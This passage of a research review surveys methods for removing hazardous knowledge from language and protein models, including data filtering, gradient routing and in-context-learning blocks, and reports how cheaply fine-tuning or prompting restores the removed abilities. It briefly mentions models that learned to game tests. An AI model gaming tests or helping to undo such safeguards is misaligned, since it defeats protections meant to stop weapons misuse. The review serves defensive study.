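This is probably what one should expect. Only circuit breaking stops the model from using the abstract, and fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. Filtering survives fine-tuning but doesn't stop the model from using text it is given. Two defences that fail in different ways are better than one, provided that an attacker can't use both attacks at once, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it the abstract.

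The exam is deliberately easy. Each answer is in a short abstract, and the model doesn't have to search for it or combine it with anything. The exam shows that a filtered model can report what a document says, but not that it could use a long document to carry out a difficult task. Even leading models often fail at such tasks on CL-bench.

A filtered model can still learn from what it reads, and O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company that keeps its weights private could offer everyone the filtered model and connect it to a library of the removed material only for trusted users.

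### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole book, even if it is a history of the Panama Canal with only three sentences about malaria. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the model's ability in biology, the most closely related subject.

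Labelling every token in a large body of text takes several steps:

1. The researchers start with a language model whose activations others have already broken down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable theme. They select about 600 features that respond to medical themes.
2. They run this model on sample texts. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of the features. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
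3. Doing this for the entire training data would cost too much, so they train a small classifier to reproduce the labels. It reads the text in both directions, because "virus" means something else in an article about computers.
4. The classifier labels all the training data.

There are then two ways to keep the model from learning the labelled tokens. Training normally minimises the loss added up over all tokens. Rathi and Radford minimise

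L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gives it, and m_t is 0 if that token is medical and 1 otherwise. In loss masking, this is the only change. The model gets no practice at predicting medical tokens, but it still reads them when it predicts later ones. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the text.

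In the sentence "Workers took quinine against malaria, and the canal opened in 1914", the classifier might label "quinine against malaria". With loss masking, the model still reads "quinine" before predicting "canal" and may learn something about how the word is used. With removal, the model learns nothing about quinine from this sentence, but it has to process a sentence with a gap in it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown,

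slowdown = C / C′

where C is the amount of computation used to train the filtered model, and C′ is the amount after which an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. In other words, the model with token removal was as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with less than a seven-thousandth of the training. Both figures grew with model size.

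The 7,000-fold slowdown describes training on filtered text. An attacker would fine-tune on medical text, which is much more efficient, and so wouldn't need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the ability.

On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When the models wrote free-form answers to patients' questions, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers at least tenfold. One reply described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. At 521 million parameters, token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

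Rathi and Radford found that a model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject after that subject's tokens have been removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-removal model learns to refuse easily because it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

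Errors in the labels are more of a problem. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers added random errors, the filter quickly became less effective. In larger models, removing more text made up for a poor classifier, but it also somewhat reduced their other capabilities. The researchers also warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

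Filtering's advantage over unlearning was smaller here than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. Much of the difference probably comes from how recovery is defined. Here, a model has recovered once it predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. Part of that is learning how medical papers are written, which should take less text than learning the particular facts tested on an exam.

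### Training against the subject from the start

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to make a filtered model harder to retrain. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The ordinary training in between may be why gradient ascent does less damage here than it tends to do to a finished model.

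The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

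At the larger size, recovering the capability took about 20 times as much effort after gradient ascent as after filtering alone. Compared with an unfiltered model, gradient ascent raised the loss by 0.01 on general text and by 0.59 on biology questions. Filtering alone raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44.

The model learns the subject more slowly than one that was never trained on it, which exact unlearning could not achieve. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from teaching false facts. Lowering the probability of the real text seems to work better than training the model on false alternatives, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

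In absolute terms, though, the protection is very small. Two million tokens is 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning on that much text would take less than a minute on one H100, an Nvidia chip that rents for about $4 an hour, although finding good settings would take longer.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

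Developers of biological models already use data filtering as a safeguard. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids much as other language models learn to predict words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the models' weights.

The company EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open. This substantially worsened the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms that include animals, plants and fungi. Outsiders can't say exactly how much ability this removed, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with.

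*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with ESM-2, an older and simpler design. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

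Filtering hurt prediction much more on viral proteins than on other proteins. On viral proteins, the loss of the 650-million-parameter model rose by 0.161 nats, which lowers the probability it assigns to the correct amino acid by about 15%. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats, which changes that probability by less than 1%.

The researchers tested predictions about mutations by comparing each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. At 3 billion parameters, removing the viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins. Removing them had no significant effect in models with 150 million parameters or fewer.

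That average is misleading because most of the fall came from one family, the retroviruses. Their correlation fell by 0.342, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline. The correlation for some other families hardly changed. The unfiltered model was also best at predicting retrovirus proteins, so its correlation had further to fall there. A developer who reported only the average would overstate the protection for most of the other families.

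Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting viral mutations, while the filtered ones improved only 36% as much (margin of error 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

But fine-tuning on the removed families easily restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, training the 3-billion-parameter model to fill in viral amino acids, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The fine-tuned models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth of what they regained.

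Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence for Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, partly restoring one of the model's missing abilities with about 29 hours on H100 hardware. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that this kind of filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it outright.

These experiments measure how well models predict viral proteins, and nobody has established how those scores relate to the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

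### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover a filtered capability. This seems to contradict Maiwald and colleagues, who found that they need more.

Part of the disagreement over whether recovery gets easier or takes more computation as models grow comes from the unit of measurement. In Glarou and Jaggi's models with document filtering alone, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. The largest model was pretrained on about nine times as many tokens, so the share of pretraining tokens needed for recovery fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. But each token also takes about nine times as much computation in the largest model, so the total computation needed for recovery rose about sevenfold.

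Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on 315 billion tokens, so a larger share of pretraining in their study means more tokens. They expected larger models to need fewer tokens to recover, because larger models learn faster. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also put them further behind than smaller models.

The evidence for this trend is strong only up to 650 million parameters. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter one, so it would use about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs if it needed the same number of tokens. That is well within the measured range, so the number of tokens needed may have stopped rising, even though total computation certainly rose.

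These results provide little evidence about models hundreds of times larger. O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest filtered human-language model in these studies, but they trained only one size. If recovering a filtered capability keeps getting harder as models grow, filtering could eventually become a serious obstacle, unless capable models can learn a subject from a handful of examples.

### What durability is worth when computing is cheap

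A developer who says that a safeguard resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is describing an amount of computation. For an attacker, computation is only one of the costs:

cost of recovery = computing + suitable data + expertise

Computing is the smallest of these. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack costs about $50. The filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of that attack, but O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

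Expertise is probably becoming easier to get too. Fine-tuning is already routine in biology. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 253 of the 1,196 models in its database are fine-tuned versions of existing models, most often from the ESM-2 family. GovAI says one way coding agents change the risk is that language models can help people remove safeguards.

The remaining obstacle for an attacker is getting the data, and O'Brien and colleagues hope mainly for this one to hold. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless proxy for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time, and that the dangerous material itself would be even harder to assemble.

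The difficulty with this argument is that a filter for a public web dataset removes only public text. If there was enough of it to teach the model a dangerous subject, a determined attacker could in principle collect it too, but would lack a curated selection. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most sensitive. The model learned less from them than from the same amount of WMDP's expert-chosen papers. So curation helps, although O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap to narrow for an attacker who has everything the filter removed.

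The protection from filtering therefore depends on the subject. Medical papers and most viral protein sequences are free to download, so filtering them out delays someone by only hours. The protection would last longer against someone who needs unpublished results or practical knowledge that only a few laboratories have, but a model trained on public text wouldn't have learned much of that anyway. The case for filtering is strongest when the information is public but scattered and takes an expert to put together.

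Controlling access to the data could make filtering last longer. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly on those families. The models did not readily learn to predict one family's proteins well from data on the others. If that holds for newly discovered viruses, an attacker with a filtered model would still need their sequences, and whoever holds the sequences could decide who gets them.

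## Can a dangerous capability be confined to removable parameters?

If a data filter misses some dangerous text, the model learns from it along with everything else. Filtering also produces a single model that lacks knowledge of the filtered subject, such as virology, so a version for vaccine researchers would need its own training run. Gradient routing is meant to avoid both problems. The model trains on all the data, including the dangerous text, but the developer controls which parameters learn from which text. If the knowledge of virology ends up in known parameters, the developer can delete those parameters afterwards.

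In models with up to 5 billion parameters, confining a dangerous capability to removable parameters works about as well as filtering the training data, and better when many labels are missing. But it removes knowledge of a subject and leaves in place the circuits that let the model learn from a prompt.

### Controlling which parameters learn

Each training step adjusts a parameter according to its gradient, which shows how the model's loss on a text would change if the parameter increased slightly. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask. In the simplest version, a parameter w changes by

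w ← w − η · a(x) · g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient on text x, η is a small constant, and a(x) is 1 if w may learn from this text and 0 if it may not. Suppose a virology paper produces a gradient of 0.3 for a shared parameter and 0.2 for a removable one. If their masks are 0 and 1, only the removable parameter changes, although the model used both to predict the text.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story containing words such as "forest" or "tree". They added neurons to some layers, routed chosen words from the forget set to them, deleted the neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning on other stories. When every tree story was labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing,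 routing removed more than filtering, but it also made the model somewhat worse at the other stories.

They then routed 20 words and abbreviations, such as "virus" and "PCR", to chosen neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons at first hurt performance on general text even more than on virology. After a short repair and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on general text. A rise of 0.182 means the model gives the correct token about 17% less probability. This is a modest loss of knowledge, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

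### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues block gradients while the algorithm is still passing them backwards through the layers, which also changes what the earlier layers learn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compute all the gradients normally and only then set some of them to zero. They call this selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It treats text differently depending on how sure the developer is of its subject:

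| Text | While the model reads it | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All parameters are active | Removable ones only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | The removable ones are off | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | All parameters are active | All |

The second row teaches the model to manage without the removable part, so that deleting it later does little damage.

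Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they made one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons removable. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each result as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed before it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model.

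| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% | 92 million |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the broad filter and kept more knowledge of related subjects. On general knowledge, it performed like a model trained with about 5% less compute, whereas the filtered models improved because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. Relearning biology took about as long after SGTM as after filtering, and seven times as long as after RMU, where it took only 13 million tokens.

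However, the removable part had not learned much biology. Even before the deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary one with 15% of the training. Looser masks raised this to 70%, but they also raised the biology left after the deletion from 1% to about 12% on the same scale. The full model's weakness at biology matters only if the developer also wants to offer that model to biologists.

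### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce good models both with and without the subject. A single training run gives the developer a shared core and several subjects to switch on or off:

1. The developer sorts the training data into a large core set and one smaller set for each sensitive subject.
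2. Each MLP layer gets one small extra MLP, called a module, for each subject. The original MLP, the attention layers and everything else form the core.
3. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules are active and which parameters learn.
4. After training, the developer switches off the modules for the subjects that a given user shouldn't have. For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete them, since anyone could switch them back on.

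If h is the list of numbers that enters the layer, the output is

output = E_core(h) + m_1·E_1(h) + m_2·E_2(h) + …

where E_1 is the first subject's module and m_1 is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. This is the same arithmetic as ablating an attention head, except that training has prepared the model for the loss.

| Batch | Active | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Core text | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything active |
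| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core sometimes |

GRAM has settings for how often a module joins training on core data and how often the core learns from a module's data. In the main test, a random module joined 20% of the core batches, which gets the core used to working with or without modules. The core also learned from half of the virology batches, so GRAM doesn't keep dangerous text away from the core. It relies on the module to take up most of what is specific to virology.

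### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure success with the compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown. It gives the share of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach the tested model's loss on a subject. If L(s) is the ordinary model's loss after s steps and L⁻¹ is the reverse lookup, from a loss to a number of steps, then

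compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology follows L(s) = 10 · s^(−0.1). The model finishes with a loss of 3.16. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.39, which the ordinary model reached after 50,000 steps. The compute ratio is 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5.

A developer wants a ratio near 1 on the subjects a user is allowed to access and a low ratio on the others. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in loss, and in this example a 7% higher loss halves it. It shouldn't be expected to reach zero, because a model trained without virology still learns grammar and general science, which help it predict a virology paper. The sensible comparison is therefore with a model trained on filtered data.

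### Five models from one training run

The first test used two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each got a module. This gave five profiles, one with the core alone and four with the core and one topic's module. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models and two other methods, MaxEnt and adapters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it should forget. The adapter method trains a model on core data only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each topic.

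| Compute ratio | Core | Permitted topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One prompt began with a boy who wakes to a whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small alien in the yard. With the module off, it still wrote a story, but about tiny robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

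In GRAM, letting the core learn from the special topics improves the model on the permitted topic but makes the removal of other topics less thorough. When the core never learned from the special topics, the ratio was 0.88 for the permitted topic and 0.69 for removed topics. When the core always learned from them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, and the ratio for removed topics reached 0.97 after fine-tuning.

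The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The core data had 16 billion tokens, and each subject had about 40 million. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on core, permitted and removed subjects, with a fifth of their total training compute. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens from a removed subject undid most of MaxEnt's effect but much less of GRAM's.

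The adapter method did about as well as GRAM here. If the labels are complete, a developer may not need gradient routing and could instead teach the sensitive subjects last, in a separate add-on. GRAM was better at combining subjects. Turning on all four modules left its performance on virology unchanged, whereas the adapters interfered with one another. Four modules that can be turned on in any combination give 16 possible profiles.

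### When half the labels are missing

Nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly, so Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels removed. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as core data, so half of the virology text went into the shared model. On unlabelled batches, GRAM kept every module on and updated all parameters.

With all the modules then switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters (lower is better). On core data, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99, so a generally weaker model can't account for much of the gap. The researchers had to shrink each module from 10% of the ordinary MLP's size to 1.25% for this test, which suggests that the method needs tuning for the quality of the labels.

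It is odd that this works, because nothing in the unlabelled batches tells the model to put virology in the virology module. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that they call absorption:

1. Labelled virology text creates features in the module that help to predict virology.
2. These features are also active when the model reads unlabelled virology text, and they reduce its errors there.
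3. Smaller errors mean smaller gradients, so the rest of the model has less reason to learn the same features.

In an early experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's residual stream. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although nobody had routed them.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they turned off the masks, Spanish text still produced much larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than in the rest. They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, and afterwards the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. The leak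 shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

This is good evidence that knowledge collects in the removable part, but it doesn't establish why. The other parameters also received gradients from Spanish text that were only slightly smaller than those from English, and Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient size doesn't fully explain the result. Roland and colleagues treat absorption as a hypothesis for their own result and haven't tested it directly. Whether they are right matters because a developer would be relying on absorption to handle the documents that no classifier had caught.

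### Does it work in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with all the data labeled. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, while performance on core data held steady. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, whereas a larger share of what big models learn from virology papers is virology, which they can't learn from the core data.

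Fine-tuning also restored less of the removed capability in larger models, but this trend partly results from the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, while the training data grew with the model. By my calculation, the attacker's text amounted to about 22% of a subject's training data at the smallest model size and 0.2% at the largest. An attacker would presumably collect more text for a larger model.

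The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. With the module on, GRAM did better on virology than intended at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues had fixed a flaw that mixed core gradients into the modules' updates, but they kept training the model on the extra virology text they had added to compensate for it.

A model with 5 billion parameters is far smaller than frontier models. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the trends continue at that scale, and they expect that building GRAM into a company's training system would take significant effort. Ward, Hu and colleagues have since used routing in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026), but to remove a habit of gaming tests rather than a body of knowledge.

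### Finished models and later training

GRAM has to be used from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) presents REX, a method meant to move knowledge into removable parts after a model has learned it. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into many small networks called experts and use a few for each token. REX copies the experts that the model uses more for biology text than for general text, weakens the originals, and continues training so that only the copies learn from biology text. The developer then deletes the copies.

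In the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Some knowledge remained in the original experts and in parameters that REX never changes, so Jin and colleagues finish by applying RMU lightly. Part of the removal therefore depends on RMU, which other researchers have found easy to reverse.

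REX also bears on whether a developer's further training of the model to follow instructions would reinforce the separation or wear it away, which Roland and colleagues leave open. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, REX's score on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But with REX, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this training and deletes them again before release. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer's own later training, but weaker evidence about an outsider who fine-tunes the released model.

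Some methods with similar names suppress knowledge without confining it to removable parameters. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo et al., 2026) adds small gates to a finished model to suppress certain neurons when an unwanted concept comes up. The original weights don't change, so anyone who has them can leave out the gates.

### Millions of removable sources

GRAM gives each broad subject its own module, and Roland and colleagues have tried up to 20 modules in a small model. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) make each of about six million Wikipedia articles removable. Every MLP layer in their model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title determines which 100 sink neurons are active when the model reads it, so two articles share only one or two on average.

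Ghosal and colleagues don't mask any gradients, so the shared neurons learn from every article, but updates from millions of other articles keep disrupting what they learn about any one. Each article's own sink neurons are disrupted much less. They therefore learn the facts specific to that article first and leave little for the shared neurons to learn, which closely resembles absorption.

When an article's sink neurons were off, the 1-billion-parameter model lost the facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared in others, much like a model retrained without the article. In a separate test with the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO, an unlearning method, within ten steps. The model with the Harry Potter sink off relearned the books only about as fast as a model that had never seen them. Scores on four general benchmarks matched those of a standard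 model.

This method is better suited to removing a single article at a publisher's request than to removing knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Knowledge that recurs across many sources ends up in the shared neurons, and much dangerous knowledge presumably recurs this way. A developer could define all of virology as one source, but would have to do it before training, because Ghosal and colleagues have no solution yet for removal requests that don't match a predefined source. They also haven't tested models above 1 billion parameters or the effects of later training.

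### What stays in the shared core

In all these designs, the shared part keeps whatever the model needs to handle the permitted text. Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. In such cases, Cloud and colleagues hope only for a better trade-off than filtering offers.

The core also contains the attention layers. GRAM's modules are all MLPs, and REX freezes attention while it moves knowledge between experts. Ghosal and colleagues also leave attention alone. Induction heads and function-vector heads therefore stay active no matter which subjects the developer removes. SGTM does set aside one attention head in 32, but the other 31 learn from all the remaining text and stay in the model.

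A model without its virology module should thus still be able to learn from a virology paper in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have this weakness, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Roland and colleagues measured loss on ordinary documents and did not test for this weakness. Their measure probably includes some in-context learning anyway, since a model can copy a protein's name from an earlier paragraph without knowing what the protein does.

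Routing would be hard to apply to the learning mechanism itself. It requires some text that exercises the unwanted ability and some that doesn't, but tax forms, novels and virology papers all train the same attention heads to pick up names and patterns from earlier in the text.

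## Can in-context learning be blocked for one subject only?

A developer could also leave the attention heads alone and train the model to stop learning from its prompt when the prompt contains forbidden material.

*ICLGuard* (Si, Backes and Zhang, 2024) was the first attempt to block in-context learning for one subject only. The model lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples on a chosen dataset and mostly kept it on others. Some unlearning methods have since produced a similar block by accident. Where researchers have looked inside the model, the block seems to come from something that recognises the forbidden material, while the learning circuits remain largely intact.

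### How ICLGuard works

Si and colleagues have in mind a company that wants to forbid certain uses of its model, such as judging the sentiment of a political group's tweets. The company freezes the model and trains a small add-on by a common technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where an attention layer used to multiply its input x by a matrix of weights W, it now computes

h = W·x + B·A·x

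and training changes only A and B, which are much smaller than W. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers, while A and B together contain about 82,000 at the size that Si and colleagues used.

The add-on learns from the sum of three losses:

1. The disable loss covers the target data. The company combines 100 target texts with 40 different sets of 16 worked examples, which gives 4,000 prompts. For each prompt, it takes the original model's probabilities for the next token and sets those of the possible labels to zero. The add-on learns to reproduce the result.
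2. The maintenance loss protects in-context learning on everything else. The company can't collect all other data, so it has the original model write random texts and gives them random labels. On prompts made from these texts, the guarded model has to give the same probabilities as the original.
3. The utility loss covers ordinary text without worked examples, where the guarded model's internal activations have to stay close to the original's.

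Suppose the original model is given 16 examples and then a sentence of financial news, and it assigns probabilities of 70% to "positive", 20% to "neutral" and 5% to "negative". The disable loss pushes all three probabilities towards zero, so it doesn't train the model to favour the right label over the wrong ones.

### What the block did and what it damaged

The main tests used LLaMA-13B, a model that Meta released in 2023, and four classification datasets. Two cover sentiment, one in financial news and the other in film reviews. In the third, the model sorts questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place, and in the fourth it sorts news articles into four topics. The table gives accuracy with 16 examples in the prompt.

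| Blocked dataset | Financial news | Film reviews | Question types | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 93% | 70% | 90% |
| Financial news | 31% | 80% | 68% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 71% | 41% | 68% | 88% |
| Question types | 76% | 93% | 13% | 89% |
| News topics | 62% | 92% | 71% | 21% |

Accuracy on the blocked dataset fell to about chance. With only 100 test examples per dataset, changes of a few points on the other datasets mean little. The larger side effects were on similar datasets. Blocking news topics lowered accuracy on financial news by 18 points, and blocking sentiment in financial news lowered accuracy on film reviews by 13 points, which Si and colleagues attribute to the overlapping labels.

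They also blocked financial news with some of the losses left out. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Losses used | Financial news | Film reviews | Question types | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | −52 | −34 | −38 | −67 |
| Disable and maintenance | −49 | −49 | −9 | −29 |
| Disable and utility | −50 | −32 | −53 | −70 |
| All three | −49 | −13 | −2 | −8 |

The disable loss alone damages in-context learning in general, so the other two losses must provide the selectivity. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research reporting that fine-tuning can make a model worse at learning from examples even when that isn't the aim. The model in the third row lost between 32 and 70 points on every few-shot test but predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, so testing only ordinary text prediction can miss this kind of damage.

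The block was less selective in two other models of the same size. Blocking in-context learning on financial news also lowered accuracy on news topics, from 78% to 30% in OPT-13B and from 77% to 37% in Cerebras-13B. Si and colleagues suspect this happened because the news articles resemble these models' pretraining data, but another reason may be that both datasets consist of news. Within the LLaMA family, the block seemed to work better in larger models. Accuracy on financial news was still 51% in the 7-billion-parameter model after the block, but it fell to 31% in the 30-billion-parameter model, which lost at most 4 points on any other dataset.

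Si and colleagues then tried to get around the block on financial news. Rewording the template around the examples raised accuracy to 46% at best, and using 4 examples instead of 16 raised it to 52%. Changing the label words lowered it to 17%. The add-on had therefore generalized beyond the exact prompts in its training data.

In their last experiment, they blocked in-context learning of English-to-German translation. The model's score with 16 examples fell from 18.2 to 1.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. But the original model scored 7.2 when given only an instruction to translate, and the utility loss is meant to preserve what the model does without examples. So a user could probably get around the block more easily by just asking for a translation. The add-on is also separate from the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave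 it out.

### What came after ICLGuard

The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) groups ICLGuard with other methods that make a model work on permitted data and fail on the rest. Some later work on authorization, such as *Catch-Only-One* (2025), puts the restriction in the data instead, recoding a user's data so that one authorized model can use them while other models perform close to chance. This protects the owner of the data, but it doesn't stop a model from learning from a virology paper that anyone can download and paste into a prompt.

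Nobody appears to have published a direct follow-up that blocks in-context learning for a hazardous subject. The most informative later evidence comes from researchers who consider this kind of block a flaw.

### How unlearning blocks a subject by accident

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has unlearned information can still use it when the prompt supplies it, an ability they call contextual utility. They applied six unlearning methods to two small open-weight models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, mostly to remove knowledge of 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then asked the models about these authors, first with the question alone and then with the answer included in the prompt. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with a person on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

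All six methods reduced contextual utility in Gemma, by 15.5% to 100%. In Qwen, five of them reduced it by 13.4% to 100%, and the sixth, UNDIAL, barely reduced it. In one test, the prompt said that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After unlearning with NPO, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it produced meaningless word fragments.

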